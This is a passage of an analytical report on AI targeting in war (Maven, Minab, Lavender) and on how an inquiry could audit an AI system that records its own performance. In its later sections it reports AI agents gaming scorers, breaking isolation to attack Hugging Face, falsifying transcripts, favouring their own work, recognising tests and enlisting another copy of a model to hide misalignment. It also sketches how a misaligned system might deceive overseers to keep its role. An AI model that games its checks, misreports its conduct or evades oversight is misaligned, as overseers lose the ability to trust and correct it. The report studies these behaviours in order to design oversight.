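The rules for strikes also changed in 2017, when President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" shortly before Maven arrived. Commanders there had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened these rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Either change could have increased both the number of strikes and the risk to civilians, even without Maven.

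The Intercept acknowledges these factors and says that establishing AI's role in civilian harm is "nigh impossible" because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. A stronger study would compare Somalia with a country where the same rules had changed but Maven was not yet in use. Comparing individual strikes with and without AI under the same rules would be better still, but only someone with access to classified records could do that.

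Airwars relies heavily on local reports, so its figures could also change if journalists and residents report more or fewer deaths. Its archived page *US Forces in Somalia* explains that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information from before 2019, so the record-keeper changed during the second of the two periods. The same page gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths since 2007, fewer than the 104 the study counts in four years, probably because the study includes a wider range of alleged strikes.

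The official figures are no more reliable. The Intercept (2020) reported that Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties from hundreds of airstrikes and raids over more than a decade. Yet the command's internal documents recorded seven reports of attacks that allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians in the first half of 2019 alone.

Airwars found no evidence that Maven had reduced civilian harm in Somalia. This fairly answers the claim that AI has already made strikes safer, but the figures do not show that it made them more dangerous either. The figures fit better with the aims of Maven's designers, who wanted to find more targets and attack them sooner after detection. More strikes can kill more civilians even if each is as accurate as before.

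Manson's book also shows how long a system's part in a strike can stay secret. In October 2019, during the raid on the Syrian compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. The public learned of Maven's part in the attack only in 2026.

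### The school at Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, an American Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports a death toll of at least 168, while *Newsweek* reports 156 civilians killed, including 120 children. The school was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guards naval base. It had once been inside the base, but satellite images show that a wall separated the two by 2016.

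A preliminary assessment by CENTCOM found that American intelligence maps did not show that the building's use had changed. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the assessment also found that the school ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. But officials told *The New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they called "human error in wartime". Scott Bade, a technology analyst at Eurasia Group, says many people were too quick to blame AI.

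Both accounts could be true. If people failed to update a map, software using it could propose the school as a military building, and a rushed officer might approve it. The officer might also have approved it from a list that human analysts had made from the old map. To find out whether AI made the mistake more likely, investigators would need to know what Maven recommended, which data it used, how long anyone reviewed the target and whether someone had warned that it was a school. Press reports have mentioned both ignored warnings and outdated intelligence.

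The Pentagon had not published the findings of its inquiry by 26 November 2026, almost nine months after the strike. Hudson objects that no American rule requires an independent audit after civilian harm on this scale. Without the findings, the public has only the word of unnamed officials and a preliminary assessment known from press reports. The officials' explanation may well be right, but the Pentagon would find it convenient, having just decided to adopt Maven throughout the military.

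### The case for AI targeting

Maven's defenders can point to benefits other than the number of targets bombed. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, said that AI had cut the time it takes to get intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Brennan credits this with making American crews safer from Iranian threats. The benefit is plausible, since a warning that arrives half an hour late may be useless to a pilot, but Conley belongs to the service that uses the tool.

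The system also saves staff. Whitworth said that a 20-person team using Maven had outperformed the 2,000-person targeting cell for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Planners could assign some of the freed staff to check doubtful targets more carefully. But Whitworth's comparison is hard to judge without knowing whether he meant the number of targets, the speed or the accuracy.

Others argue that AI could protect civilians. In *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine, Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns to reduce civilian deaths, sees a chance for armed forces to improve their record. Another contributor stresses that AI gives trained officers better data but leaves the decision to them. For example, a system that compared every proposed target with recent images might have detected the wall at Minab.

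Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told *Newsweek* that militaries rarely ask for such features and so rarely get them. In his experience, civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and AI that merely copies existing procedures can repeat these mistakes faster. He thinks the choice between a human and a machine matters less than "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards".

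Other reports suggest that better data will not always be enough. Manson says in GZERO Media's *Inside the Pentagon's AI war machine* that algorithms trained in one environment fail in another, and that operators increasingly click "accept" without seeing why the system has picked something out. Her book puts the first Maven models' detection accuracy in unfamiliar terrain below 30%. That figure is too old to describe the system of 2026, but it suggests that the military has measured accuracy and could publish newer results.

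### Ukraine's strike videos and Israel's sample check

Ukraine supports its claims about strikes more openly, through a government scheme called Army of Drones Bonus. Units film their attacks and upload the videos for officials to check. They then earn points to spend on drones and other equipment. Politico reported in 2025 that a unit received 40 points for destroying a tank and 20 for damaging one. The scheme assesses soldiers and their drones rather than an AI targeting system, but it shows how a government can require evidence for each claim before rewarding it.

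A person outside the unit reviews the footage, a check the Air Force lacked for most of the trucks its crews claimed in Laos. But soldiers choose which videos to submit, and the reviewers work for the same government. A video may show a burning tank but not whether the enemy later repaired it. Units earn double points for a destroyed tank, which gives them a reason to report damage as destruction. People outside the government see only the clips that units or officials publish, so they cannot check the totals.

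In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that the army had used an AI system called Lavender in Gaza to identify people with apparent links to Hamas. According to the magazine's intelligence sources, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names about two weeks into the war and found that Lavender was right about the link in 90% of cases, after which the army authorised its wide use. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources.

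If the account is accurate, the sample of 400 names was large enough to estimate the error rate, because chance would shift a result of 90% by only about three percentage points either way. But Lavender at one stage listed 37,000 people, so an error rate of 10% would mean about 3,700 were wrongly listed. According to Bade, the army "did some tests" and was satisfied with the margin of error.

Intelligence staff of the same army checked the sample, probably using some of the same information as the software, so they could have missed errors in the underlying intelligence. Their check also measured only whether a person had a link to Hamas, not whether he was at home when the bomb fell or who was with him. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". At that speed, he was unlikely to catch many of the one in ten names that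 the army already expected to be wrong.

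## What goes wrong, and what improves, when an AI system keeps the record of its own performance?

An AI system that chooses targets, logs its decisions and assesses the damage can leave a misleading record even if nobody intends to deceive. It can also leave a far better record than soldiers' memories. Much depends on whether anyone else has evidence about the same strikes.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

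Suppose a targeting system scores 1,000 possible sites and its users strike the 400 with the highest scores. Investigators later find that 300 of the 400 were valid targets, so 75% of the system's selections were correct. They cannot tell what share of all the valid targets the system found, because nobody inspected the other 600 sites. The share could be anywhere from a third (300 of 900), if all 600 were valid targets, to 100%, if none were.

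The problem of selective labels arises when investigators see outcomes only for the cases a decision-maker chose to act on. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as an example. A court can learn whether a defendant would commit another crime before trial only if he is free. Medical researchers have long known a similar problem as "verification bias", according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). Doctors send only some patients for a definitive test, so studying those patients alone can give a wrong estimate of how accurate a diagnosis is.

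*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) formalizes this problem by defining the observed outcome as the true outcome multiplied by a selection indicator. For air strikes, we can write this as R = S × T, where R is the recorded outcome, S is 1 if someone strikes the site and 0 otherwise, and T is 1 if the site is a valid target and 0 otherwise. The record matches the truth for sites that were struck, but R is 0 for every other site, whether or not it was a valid target. Investigators can therefore estimate the probability that T = 1 given S = 1, which is the 75% in the example. To find the share of valid targets that the system missed, they would also need the probability that T = 1 given S = 0, and the record contains no information about that.

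Statisticians can sometimes estimate the missing outcomes by comparing sites that nobody struck with similar sites that somebody did. This works only if the record includes everything relevant that the decision-maker saw and every kind of site had some chance of being struck. In war, both conditions often fail. An officer may reject a target because of a telephone warning that never reaches the file. A system with a fixed cut-off, like the one in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), reveals outcomes only for cases that score above it, so investigators have no low-scoring struck sites for comparison. The enemy also reacts. If he sees that the system finds vehicles under trees, he may move them into barns, and last month's strike results become a poor guide to the sites the system is missing now.

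Human forces have the same problem, since aircrews hunting trucks in Laos could not count the ones they never saw. But in the bail example, the police and the courts record any new crime, whatever the judge expected, while an AI system in a war may both choose the site and record what happened there.

### When the check repeats the mistake

Now suppose the system checks the same 400 strikes itself, using images taken afterwards.

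| | Valid targets | Mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites struck | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Confirmed by the system | 280 | 80 | 360 |
| Not confirmed | 20 | 20 | 40 |

The system reports that 360 of 400 strikes, or 90%, hit valid targets, but the true figure is 75%. It records 80 of its 100 mistakes as valid hits, and 20 valid hits as mistakes. It misses the 80 because whatever misled it before the strike misleads it again afterwards, not because it is lying. If it mistook farm lorries for army trucks, it may well mistake burnt farm lorries for burnt army trucks. An old map that shows a barracks where there is now a clinic will still show a barracks after the strike.

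The reported rate is the share of valid targets times the rate at which the system confirms them, plus the share of mistakes times the rate at which it confirms those. Here that is 0.75 × 93.3% + 0.25 × 80%, or 70% + 20%. The 20% consists entirely of mistakes confirmed as valid targets. An inspector who confirmed the same 280 valid targets but only 10 of the mistakes would report 72.5%, which is slightly too low but much closer to the true rate of 75%. Collecting more data would not correct the error. With 4,000 strikes and the same rates, the system would still report 90%, and the larger sample would make people more confident in the wrong number.

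The system's confirmation of a single strike is also almost no evidence that the site was valid. A struck site had a 75% chance of being valid before the check, and a confirmed site has a 78% chance (280 of 360). A failure to confirm is more informative, because half of the 40 unconfirmed sites were mistakes.

Having a different company's model do the checking helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, models from three competing companies, to choose the better of two answers in cases where the right choice was already known. The models were right 91 to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always err together. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent.

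Hossain and colleagues convert such correlations into an effective number of judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. For these three models, that is 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4. Agreement among all three would therefore give an inquiry little more evidence than one model's judgment. Adding smaller, openly available models to a panel of leading ones gave more independent evidence, because the two groups tended to make different mistakes. However, the mixed panel was slightly less accurate. Its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models.

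Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong answers. When one model marked the others' work, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given, the same error as in the strike example. These experiments used written questions, so they don't show how strongly models that read bomb-damage images share their errors. But they give an inquiry good reason to measure this before treating a second model's agreement as independent confirmation.

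### Models that favour their own work

Shared error can inflate a system's results even if the system treats its own work like anyone else's, and recent experiments suggest that many models treat their own work differently.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model had written them. To separate favouritism from quality, the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for the smallest model.

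Doctors had not finished checking the answers, but the models cannot all have ranked their own answers correctly. The correct places of eight answers must average 4.5, whereas the win rates that Ansari and colleagues report imply that the models placed their own answers at about 3.4 on average. Some of the models may have been right about themselves, but better judgment of their own work cannot fully explain these high placements.

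Hiding the models' names is the usual safeguard, but it did not reduce the bias here. When the researchers showed the names for 200 of the questions, the bias fell by about 0.09 places. The models were probably responding to something in the answers, such as a familiar style or way of reasoning. The result also depended on the measure. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did on a five-point scale, but still ranked them above 94% of the competing answers. A system that gives itself modest scores can therefore still rank itself above a rival when a government asks it to compare the two.

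A more capable model is not necessarily a fairer judge. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers of nearly equal quality. Several leading models could reliably tell good answers from bad but still strongly favoured their own. The researchers relied mainly on two other AI models to decide which answers were equal, so errors by those two models could have affected the result. Among models that interpret pictures, *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports some self-preference in every model tested, though relatively little in GPT-4o.

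The bias closest to the wartime case appears when models judge their own actions rather than their own answers. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) showed ten models the same action either as something the user wanted assessed or as something the model itself had done earlier in the conversation. Models often rated the action as safer or more correct when it appeared to be their own. In a simulation with confidential emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real leak as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but as 0 when the leak appeared to be its own act. In one test of computer code, models were five times as likely to approve an insecure change when it appeared to be their own.

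The bias was strongest when a model had actually just taken the action, and it mostly favoured bad work. Models rated a working code change above a broken one 99% of the time in a fresh conversation, but only 89% of the time when they rated their code in the same response in which they wrote it. A targeting system that assesses each strike as the next step after recommending it would work under much the same conditions. Khullar and colleagues stress that a model can show this bias without scheming.

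### Pursuing the score

Developers often train AI systems by rewarding a measured result, and a system can learn to raise its score without doing the intended job. For example, a targeting system rewarded for each confirmed hit might learn to propose buildings that collapse visibly, whether or not the enemy needed them.

When the research organisation METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested in the same way (METR 2026). Cheating meant exploiting faults in the test or breaking a task's rules instead of solving the task. METR was estimating Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which a model succeeds half the time. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

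| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which matter most for measuring a long horizon. METR usually counts such attempts as failures, but any cheating it missed would have counted as success, so even 11.3 hours could be too high. An inquiry into a wartime system would face the same choice without METR's advantage of having written the test.

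A more serious case followed in July, when OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, on computer-security problems. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate despite OpenAI's attempt to isolate them, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what had happened. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, and less to steal correct answers.

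Many of the agents were given tasks that a mistake in the test had made impossible. They could have reported this, but they looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as unethical and outside their task. Nobody had given them a reason to harm Hugging Face, and they attacked it in pursuit of a score. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, but the investigators say they noted any important removals.

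### Why a misaligned system might want a good report

A misaligned AI with longer-lasting aims could have a stronger interest in the postwar record than a system that pursues a score, which may have no aims beyond its current task.

Suppose a fault in training gives a targeting system the aim of controlling as many sensors as possible. A favourable assessment would bring it a permanent role and more sensors, while an unfavourable one might lead its owners to change its aim. It would therefore prefer the favourable assessment, as would systems with many other aims.

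Not every aim would give a system a motive to mislead. A system whose aim ends with today's task gains nothing from having a role next year. Another might be indifferent to replacement, or might never take a future inquiry into account. Training may also produce a loose collection of habits rather than one lasting aim. The argument shows that a misaligned system could have a motive to mislead, but it does not show how often such systems would arise.

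To act on the motive, the system would need influence over the inquiry's evidence, which includes the log of its recommendations, the reasons it gave, and the estimates of what each strike achieved. The more of this evidence it already supplied, the less it would have to falsify. In the example of the 400 strikes, a deceptive system could report the same 90% that the honest one did, and investigators who had only the system's own records could not tell the two apart. False claims would be much riskier where others held their own evidence, such as another agency's satellite images or the enemy's ledgers. For the same reason, investigators who find the system accurate about the strikes they can check should be cautious about assuming it was accurate about the rest.

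Good performance during the war would reveal little about the system's aims. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that the system is misaligned. If a well-aligned system and a misaligned one that needed to keep its role would each perform well 90% of the time, a good performance leaves the chance at 10%. If the misaligned system would perform well only 80% of the time, the chance falls to 9%. A long run of successes adds little if the system has the same reason to perform well each time. We would learn more from situations where the system's aims and its users' aims call for different behaviour, such as an order to hand over part of its work. These may be rare during a war, when commanders mostly want the system to do more.

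The best reply is that a badly misaligned system would probably have shown signs of it already. METR takes this view of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour rather openly, and OpenAI noticed and shared the incidents, which suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But METR might worry more if later models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. In some of the incidents OpenAI reported, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. A clean record could therefore mean that developers had fixed the problem or that they could no longer detect it.

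In experiments, AI agents have already falsified records of their own conduct without anyone asking them to. Wijk and colleagues found falsified passages, all on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. But whenever the agents gave a reason for tampering with a transcript, they wanted to fool the automated scorer and not people, so the claim that such a system would deceive a human inquiry is an inference.

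There is less evidence that AI systems are motivated to keep a role. Khullar and colleagues used a scenario from a 2025 study in which an AI assistant faces replacement and has the chance to leak confidential documents. A leak could reflect a wish to stay in place, but it has other possible explanations. In the Hugging Face case, some agents gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others. This does not look like simple self-preservation, although it does show agents pursuing something beyond their own scores. Nobody in either METR investigation reported a system trying to secure a role that would outlast the test. A system that hid its aims throughout a war and then shaped the assessment would go even further beyond what was observed in these experiments.

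### What the *Vincennes* tapes corrected

Investigators can also use a machine's records to correct human witnesses, as they did after the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a system of radar and computers that tracks aircraft and guides missiles. Its data later contradicted the first account given by Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Crowe's account with the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry. The altitude figures and signal details below come from Fogarty's *Formal investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

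| | First official account | Fogarty's inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Over 500 mph | 400 to 475 mph |
| Altitude | 7,000 to 9,000 feet and diving | Climbing, and at 13,500 feet when the missiles hit |
| Flight path | Outside the usual air corridor | Inside the corridor |
| Identification signal | That of an F-14 fighter | The airliner's assigned code, with one brief military signal, probably from another aircraft |

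The Aegis tapes recorded the airliner's position second by second and every button the operators pressed. One operator repeatedly told his superiors that the aircraft was descending, although his own display would have shown it climbing, and three of his colleagues supported him. The officer advising the captain passed the report on without looking at his own display. An inquiry that relied on memory would have had four witnesses saying that the aircraft was descending, when the tapes showed that it was climbing.

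Time reported that naval leaders had feared the disaster would discredit Aegis itself, until leaked findings blamed its operators. The evidence that cleared Aegis came from the system's own data. There were good reasons to trust this data, since couriers had taken the tapes to a Navy laboratory under a formal chain of custody, and the data agreed with information from the *Sides*, another American warship about 18 miles away. This agreement was important because the head of an Aegis program office helped analyse the tapes, much as the Patriot's program office later helped assess the Patriot.

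However, the tapes could not show why the operator misread the altitude. A medical team suggested that under stress he had fitted what he saw to the attack he expected. The data were accurate, but the large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude, and Crowe recommended improving the displays.

An AI targeting system could keep an even fuller record than Aegis did, including every image it examined and every option it rejected. Aegis mainly stored radar measurements and button presses, which investigators could interpret for themselves. But if an AI system saves only the words "military vehicle, high confidence" and deletes the picture, investigators can't test its conclusion. The record also loses its advantage over human memory if the system can change its log, or if nobody has a second record like the one from the *Sides*.

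### Running the model again on old cases

Investigators could not rerun the summer of 1945 without the atomic bomb to see what Prince Konoye and Japan's other leaders would have done. They can rerun an AI system's decision with one fact changed, if they have kept the exact model, its settings and the data it received. For example, they might add a recent photograph to the file on a building that was once a barracks. If the system recommends the building as a target in 95 of 100 runs without the photograph and in 5 of 100 with it, they have good evidence that the missing photograph affected the original recommendation.

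Each investigator can also question the same stored model from the same starting point, because the model does not change between interviews. Goering, by contrast, said that his memories grew clearer the more people asked about them. Unlike a general, a fresh copy does not remember which decisions were its own, and it may judge an action more severely than the copy that took it, as Claude Opus 4 did with the leaked emails. Starting afresh does not remove every bias, though, since the models in the medical experiment favoured their own answers even with the names hidden. A fresh copy also has no memory of why it recommended a site, so investigators who ask will get a new explanation.

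Rerunning the model is impossible if the original is gone. This could easily happen, since the Pentagon considered replacing the language model inside Maven during the war. A newer version is a poor substitute, especially if developers have since trained it on the results of the strikes, because it may then reproduce those results.

Old cases also have gaps left by selective labels. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from the decisions people hope to improve. If a revised model recommends 50 sites that nobody struck in the war, investigators may not know what was there. They can learn how the model's recommendation would have changed, but not whether an officer would have approved it or how the enemy would have responded.

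A replay may not show how a system behaves in use. Khullar and colleagues found that models often looked more reliable when they assessed stored examples than when they assessed actions they had just taken. A system might also recognise that it is being tested. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment, and thinks outsiders would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to confirm that models are not just getting better at evading monitoring. Rerunning old cases is therefore a good way to find an honest mistake, such as the use of an outdated map, but a weak test of a system that has a reason to behave well while investigators are watching.

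## How could a postwar inquiry judge an AI system that kept its own records?

An inquiry would need evidence that the system did not produce, and someone would have to collect much of it during the war. If the system reported a 90% success rate when the true rate was 75%, investigators who arrived after the ceasefire and had only its log would find only the reported rate.

### Who commissions the inquiry and chooses the questions

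The organisation that wants the system to keep its role should not commission the inquiry. Congress could commission it by law and give it a separate budget, so that the Pentagon could not end the work by withdrawing money or staff. A service with a stake in the result can sometimes commission an honest inquiry, as the Air Force did after the Gulf War, but that inquiry's honesty depended on a Secretary who wanted an outside director.

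The director should invite questions from the system's supporters, its critics and the services competing for the same money, then publish all the questions and explain any rejections. Readers of the Survey's reports in 1945 could not have known that an officer had proposed a broader question about the value of strategic bombing and been turned down by his superior.

The inquiry should also ask separately whether the system chose good targets and whether it kept an accurate record. A system that is right 75% of the time but reports being right 90% of the time might still choose targets better than people do. Its owners could then let it keep proposing targets and have someone else assess the damage.

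### Measures and comparisons

Before seeing any results, the investigators should write down what counts as a valid target, how they will treat sites that nobody can inspect, and what score would support a continued role for the system. Suppose the system proposes a warehouse that the enemy's army emptied a week before the strike. The system's supporters may count the warehouse as a valid target because the army had used it, while critics may count it as a mistake. Either definition could be reasonable, but people who choose one after seeing the scores can pick whichever gives the result they want.

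An inquiry would also need to compare the system's score with how often human planners would have been right given the same intelligence. A system that is right 75% of the time is an improvement if the planners would have been right 65% of the time, but it does harm if they would have been right 90% of the time.

One way to judge the system is to pick one target file in 20 at random during the war and give the raw intelligence to a separate team that cannot see the AI's recommendation. Commanders could still act on either answer, so they would not have to leave a known threat alone for the sake of an experiment. The team would take up staff time, and it might work more carefully than an ordinary one because its members would know that someone was measuring them. Another way is to use delays that will happen anyway. If technicians can install a new version at only one of two headquarters this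 month, a coin toss could decide which gets it first.

Investigators should also give their data to researchers in other agencies, and publish whatever they safely can, so that others can test their conclusions. Gentile complains that later writers have treated the Survey as a primary source, although its authors interpreted the evidence through their own attitudes.

### What must be kept during the war

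| What to keep | Why investigators could not recover it later |
|---|---|
| The exact model, its settings and its instructions | The supplier may replace the model within months |
| The images and messages the system received | Operators may delete them to save space |
| Every site it considered, including those it rejected | The record of strikes does not show which targets it missed |
| A label on each strike showing what the AI did | Officers forget, and the target file may not mention it |
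| Officers' reasons for accepting or rejecting a recommendation | People explain their decisions differently once they know the results |
| Early images of struck sites from another agency | The enemy repairs buildings and removes wreckage |
| Target files that a team worked on without the AI | Nobody can recreate the same conditions after the war |

The system must not be able to alter these records. An agency outside the chain of command for targeting could receive a copy of each record as soon as the system creates it, and store it where users can add files but not change them. The agency could also send Congress a daily hash of the files, a short code calculated from their contents. If anyone later changed a file, the files would no longer match the hash Congress had received. But a matching hash cannot show that an entry was true when the system wrote it, so investigators need the original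 images as well as the system's descriptions of them.

Contractors should not hold the only copy of an AI system's records. The office of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which checks whether new weapons work in realistic conditions, relied on a nonprofit contractor to manage its test data. A reorganisation in 2025 halted the support contract and disrupted the office's access to data for about two months, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). GAO has since asked whether the Pentagon needs its own data store. The risk would be greater with an AI targeting system, because the company holding the records might also have sold the system.

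### What 50 or 200 ground checks could show

Suppose the system reports that 90% of 4,000 strikes hit valid targets, but the true figure is 75%. Inspectors choose a sample of strikes at random, so neither the system nor its users can control which strikes are checked. The standard error measures how far a sample's result typically falls from the truth by chance. It is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true share of strikes that hit valid targets and n is the number of strikes checked. When p is 0.75, the standard error is 6.1 percentage points for 50 checks and 3.1 for 200.

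About 95% of samples fall within two standard errors of the true rate. If the inspectors checked 50 strikes, they would therefore usually find that between 63% and 87% of them hit valid targets. With 200 checks, the range would narrow to between 69% and 81%. Both ranges lie below 90%, but the upper end of the first is uncomfortably close to it.

The investigators could decide beforehand to reject the system's claim if they found at least 10 mistakes in 50 checks, or 30 in 200. These are the chances that they would reject it.

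| True share of valid targets | 50 checks | 200 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 2% |
| 85% | 21% | 53% |
| 80% | 56% | 97% |
| 75% | 84% | Over 99% |

The investigators would miss the exaggeration about one time in six with 50 checks, and almost never with 200. Even with 200, they would miss an exaggeration of five points nearly half the time. The size of the campaign hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it, so they would learn almost as much from 200 checks if there were 13,000 targets, as in Iran, as they would if there were 4,000.

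A random sample can easily miss rare disasters. If one strike in 500 hit a school, a sample of 200 strikes would have only a one-in-three chance of including one that did. Inspectors should therefore also investigate every credible report of serious civilian harm, but leave those cases out of the calculation unless they were also in the random sample.

Inspectors should draw a separate sample from the sites the system rejected. In the earlier example, nobody struck 600 of the 1,000 possible sites. If inspectors checked 100 of those 600 and found that 20 had been valid targets, they could estimate that the system had missed about 120. It would have found 300 of about 420 valid targets, or about 71%. Inspectors would need images of these sites from the time, because a truck park may be an empty field by the end of the war.

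### A second AI model as inspector

A second AI model could examine all 4,000 strikes at little cost, but its agreement with the first might add almost no evidence. Both models might read the same outdated map or blurred image, and the contractor might have built them on the same underlying model. Even models from competing companies tend to make the same mistakes on written questions. If the first model were misaligned, the second might also help conceal the misalignment. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to do this.

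Inspectors could use the ground checks to test the second model before anyone relies on it. In a sample of 200, they would expect about 50 mistakes, of which the first system would have wrongly confirmed about 40. If the second model rejected 32 of those 40, it would be a useful check on ordinary errors. If it rejected only six, it would mostly be repeating the first system's errors. A model that did well could then help inspectors find doubtful strikes outside the sample, for instance by listing those on which the two systems disagreed.

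### When the enemy still holds the territory

An attacker that has not occupied the country usually needs the enemy's permission to inspect the sites it bombed, and Iran has refused even international inspectors access to its bombed nuclear sites. Missing sites weaken the check, and inspecting more of the accessible sites does not fix this.

Suppose inspectors draw a sample of 200 sites, reach 140 and find that 105 of these were valid targets. Even if the other 60 were all valid, the total would be 165, or 82.5%, which is well below the claimed 90%. But if they reach only 80 sites and find 60 valid targets, the other 120 could bring the total to 180, or exactly 90%. The inspectors could then no longer rule out the claim, although three-quarters of the sites they reached were valid in both cases.

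Investigators should not assume that the sites they reach are typical. The government of the bombed country has more reason to show them a bombed clinic than a bombed ammunition depot, so a guided tour would probably make the system look worse than it was. As part of a ceasefire, the attacker could seek permission for neutral inspectors to visit randomly chosen sites. If that failed, investigators would have to rely on intercepted messages, witnesses who had left the country, and satellite images from an agency that does not use the system, none of which can fully replace a visit.

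### What a perfect count would leave out

Even if inspectors reached every site and correctly judged whether it was a valid target, they would have measured the system's performance but not its effectiveness. The ball-bearing plants at Schweinfurt were valid targets, but the US Strategic Bombing Survey found no evidence that attacks on the ball-bearing industry had a measurable effect on essential war production.

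Even a perfect count would not reveal the system's own aims, because a misaligned system might choose valid targets to keep its role.

Commanders could test for such a motive during the war. They could tell the system which half of its strikes, chosen at random, another agency will inspect, and then compare the system's damage estimates for the two halves. With 2,000 strikes in each half, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than two percentage points. If the system confirmed 90% of the strikes it expected nobody to inspect and only 80% of the others, its reporting would clearly depend on whether it expected a check.

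A difference between the two rates could still have an innocent explanation, since the warning might make the system examine the images more carefully. If the rates were the same, a misaligned system might have guessed the purpose of the test or decided to exaggerate consistently. The test could therefore expose some deceptive systems, but passing it would not prove that a system was honest.

### Who could do the work now

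The Pentagon's testing office has some of the skills such an inquiry would need. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals that included malfunctioning M16 rifles in Vietnam, according to an August 2026 letter from Democratic members of Congress to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Its director reports to both the Secretary and Congress. POGO, a group that monitors government waste and abuse, explains that operational tests are meant to show whether a weapon will be useful in combat, not just whether it meets its technical specifications.

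The office is now much smaller, after Hegseth ordered it on 27 May 2025 to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. Accounts of the cut differ because they start from different totals. Military Times (2025) reported an existing staff of 82 civilians and 12 military personnel, which makes the cut about half. GAO's figures, quoted in the letter to Hegseth, count authorised civilian positions, which fell 76%, from 126 to 30.

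Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that staffing had partly recovered to 45 positions by September 2025. The 30 civilians and 15 military personnel in Hegseth's order also total 45, so staffing may not have recovered at all.

The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 but only 173 in fiscal 2025, partly because some had finished testing or ended. The remaining staff told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, subjects they did not know well, or both. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route for new weapons, and its staff feared that the services might use this route to avoid realistic tests. GAO found a greater risk that faulty weapons would reach troops, but no confirmed case. An office this short of specialists could advise an inquiry into Maven but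 would struggle to run one.

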